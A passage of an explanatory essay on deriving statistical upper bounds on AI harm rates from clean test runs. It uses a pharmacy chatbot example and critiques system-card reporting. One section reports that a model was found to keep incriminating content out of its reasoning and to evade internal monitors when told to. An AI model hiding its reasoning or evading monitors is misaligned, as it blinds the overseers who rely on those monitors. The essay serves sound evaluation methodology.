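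Kaur also proposes a template with 22 fields, which a developer fills in for each model and each category of harm. In outline, it asks for:

| Subject | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| The test | The harm and the threat it represents, the procedure, and whether a trial is a prompt or a whole campaign |
| Counts | Trials, violations and answers sampled per prompt |
| Related prompts | Their correlation and the effective number of trials |
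| Bounds | An exact 95% bound, and another that allows for the correlation |
| Power | The smallest difference the test was meant to detect, fixed beforehand, and the chance of detecting it |
| Strength of evidence | How often the procedure finds harm in unsafe and in acceptable models, and the threshold set by costs and prior odds |
| Reach | How closely the prompts resemble each kind of real use, and how results change with rewording and new attacks |
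| Conclusion | The strongest claim the design supports, and whether the harm may be too rare for any feasible test |

In the last case, Kaur wants the developer to say that clean runs can't certify the model for this harm and to name the evidence it relies on instead.

The developer already has the facts needed to fill in most of these fields, but current practice is far from this standard. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave both an exact number of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. None of the documents gave the information about related prompts that a reader would need to interpret the rate. The template has no field for trials that never finished or for the safeguards that were on, so a tester should add both.

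### From 2,000 clean prompts to a statement

Suppose a pharmacy has a chatbot that must never recommend a dose of a prescription medicine. Its testers write 80 question templates based on customers' messages and word each one in 25 ways, which gives 2,000 prompts. An automated judge checks one answer to each prompt and flags none.

If the prompts were independent, the 95% upper bound would be 0.15%. But in a test of an earlier version of the chatbot, which did produce violations, results within a template had a correlation of about 0.1. At that correlation, the 2,000 prompts give about as much information as 588 independent ones, and the bound rises to 0.51%.

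This adjustment is an approximation. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* shows how far off it can be, using two models of repeated attempts at a set of tasks. Both have an average success rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.1. With unlimited attempts, the share of tasks solved rises to 100% in one model but only 53% in the other. The effective-sample formula predicts 65% for both.

For the pharmacy, the approximate bound of 0.51% is conservative if the correlation is right. The beta-binomial model gives a bound of 0.30%. If most templates never fail and a few fail about one time in ten, the bound is 0.41%, and no other way of giving each template its own fixed failure rate produces a higher bound at this correlation.

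The judge may also have missed violations. The testers gave it ten answers that contained a forbidden recommendation, and it caught six. Dividing 0.51% by this 60% detection rate gives 0.85%. But ten answers are a small sample, and the 95% lower bound on the detection rate is only 30%. Dividing by 30% instead gives 1.7%, with a joint confidence of at least 90%.

| Calculation | Upper bound on the violation rate |
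|---|---|
| 2,000 independent prompts | 0.15% |
| Allowing for correlation within templates | 0.51% |
| If the judge catches 60% of violations | 0.85% |
| If the judge catches only 30% | 1.7% |

The final bound is 11 times the one the testers started with. The pharmacy could then report:

> In November 2026 the test team ran the first test of version 4.2 of the chatbot, sending it 2,000 prompts with its usual filter on. The prompts came from 80 templates based on customers' messages, with 25 wordings each. All 2,000 trials finished. An automated judge looked for recommended doses of prescription medicines and flagged none. In a separate check, it caught 6 of 10 answers that contained one. With 90% confidence, the chatbot recommends a dose of a prescription medicine in at most 1.7% of its answers to questions like these. This assumes that the templates are a fair sample of customers' questions,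 that results within a template have a correlation of at most 0.1, and that the ten answers in the separate check are typical of the violations the chatbot would produce. The team did not test conversations longer than one message, languages other than English, or people trying to get round the filter. The bound does not apply after a change to the model, its instructions or the filter.

The pharmacy can also use the calculation to see where more work would help. If the testers checked the judge on 100 known violations and it caught 60, the bound would fall from 1.7% to about 1.0%. To get the same improvement from extra prompts, they would need about 54 new templates, or 1,350 prompts. Extra wordings of the old templates would help much less, since doubling the wordings lowers the 0.51% only to 0.44%, while doubling the templates lowers it to 0.25%.

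### Reading a system card

AI developers usually publish their test results in a *system card* when they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) answers several of the questions a reader should ask:

| Question | What OpenAI reports | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Which system did the testers use? | The model without its production safeguards for jailbreaks, but with protections on for under-18s | The results describe two different systems |
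| Do the inputs resemble real use? | Many are deliberately difficult conversations | The error rates don't estimate failures in ordinary use |
| Was the search new to the model? | Half the fixed jailbreak prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training | Good results are less likely to reflect memorised attacks |
| Could the attacker try again? | In one test, the model succeeded only if it resisted every attempt | The result bears on an adversarial claim as well as on an average |

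Astra scored higher than the earlier models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on the fixed jailbreak prompts, but the gap probably overstates how much safer Astra is against attacks designed for Astra. OpenAI explains that the two models scored lower partly because attackers had designed those prompts to break earlier models.

A very high success rate is hard to interpret without the number of trials behind it. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content such as web pages. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once within about 330 tries. OpenAI reports 99.99% for attacks in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions. One failure in 10,000 independent trials would give that percentage, but the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 2,100, nearly five times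 the observed rate.

A comparison of two models also depends on whether the oracle works equally well on both. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade internal monitors when told to. If the monitor caught half as large a share of Astra's violations as of Sol's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if it misbehaved just as often.

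A real improvement is still plausible. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, and most of OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes from tests that instructed the model to evade. OpenAI could help settle the question by planting the same violations in runs of both models and reporting the share the monitor caught in each.

OpenAI writes that it has seen no evidence of Astra hiding its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. How much this shows depends on whether the same method would have detected the behaviour in a model trained to do it. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

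One result in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is an example of an entry under "unknown". In a test of influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with a higher risk level. The test used simulated people and appeared too easy to show differences between strong models, so Anthropic called the result inconclusive instead of counting it as a pass.

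### What official documents ask for

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that finding no risks does not imply that the risks are low, because bugs often evade detection, especially when testers have little access or few resources. It also states that AI developers can't yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviour, whereas other safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability targets. The pharmacy's 1.7% is a much weaker claim than such an assurance, since it covers only one kind of question and depends on several assumptions.

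The review makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't require developers to report a bound. But Bengio and colleagues see a trend towards more standardised testing, disclosure and incident reporting, citing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and the G7's reporting framework. Developers are already setting up ways to comply with such rules. Anthropic, for example, has a single framework for meeting the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

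Two widely used standards are the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST and ISO/IEC 42001, under which an organisation can have its AI management certified. According to Srivastava, both describe what an organisation should achieve but not how to get from a test result to a decision. If so, an organisation could probably follow either and still report only "no violations found". US regulators issued new guidance on model risk in April 2026, but Srivastava notes that it excludes generative AI and AI agents.

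### Do bounds invite false precision?

A figure such as 1.7% can look more exact than it is. The pharmacy's bound would be about 0.5% if the correlation within templates were zero, and about 4% by the same approximation if the correlation were 0.3. A reader who sees only "1.7%" may not realize that it depends partly on an assumed correlation.

Leaving out the numerical bound on residual risk hides the assumptions behind it and lets readers substitute their own figure, while the uncertainty remains. It is better to round the bound, state the main assumptions next to it, and show how much it changes when the weakest assumption changes.

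The objection holds for tests that don't sample any defined use, such as a week of attacks by experts. A report on such a test should describe the search and its detection rate, and state that the failure rate is unknown. Srivastava's rules allow this, because they require residual risk to be reported as either an upper bound or an explicit statement that the assessor can't give one, and "never silently zero".

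### When the decision is yes or no

Someone has to decide whether to release the product, and caveats alone don't settle that decision. Srivastava proposes keeping separate records of the test result, an assessment of what it supports, and the decision. The assessor sets a maximum acceptable rate before the test. If the upper bound is at or below that rate, the evidence supports the claim. If the bound is above it, the claim is unresolved, not refuted.

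The tester also has to fix the confidence level before seeing the results, because the choice of level can determine whether the claim is supported. Suppose the pharmacy had set a maximum of 2%. At 90% confidence its bound is 1.7%, so the claim is supported. At 95% joint confidence the bound would be 2.4%, and the claim would be unresolved.

Even when a claim is supported, people may reach different decisions because mistakes would harm them to different degrees. Suppose the pharmacy thinks a violation rate of 1% is as likely as one of 0.5%, and that wrongly releasing the chatbot would do 100 times as much harm as needlessly delaying it. Under Kaur's rule, the odds of the higher rate must then fall by a factor of 100. If the judge catches 60% of violations, the clean run reduces those odds by a factor of about 6 under the effective-sample approximation and about 20 under the beta-binomial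 model. Neither reduction is enough for the pharmacy to release the chatbot, although it might be for a company that a wrong release would harm less. Neither of them could work this out from a report that contained only the result "pass".

The decision can also be a conditional yes. When a failure could cause serious harm, Srivastava would not accept a limit on the number of users as sufficient, because those users would still be exposed to the failure. The developer would need a control outside the model that stops the failure from reaching anyone, and evidence that the control works. For instance, the pharmacy could send every question that names a prescription medicine to a pharmacist, then test how many such questions still reach the chatbot.
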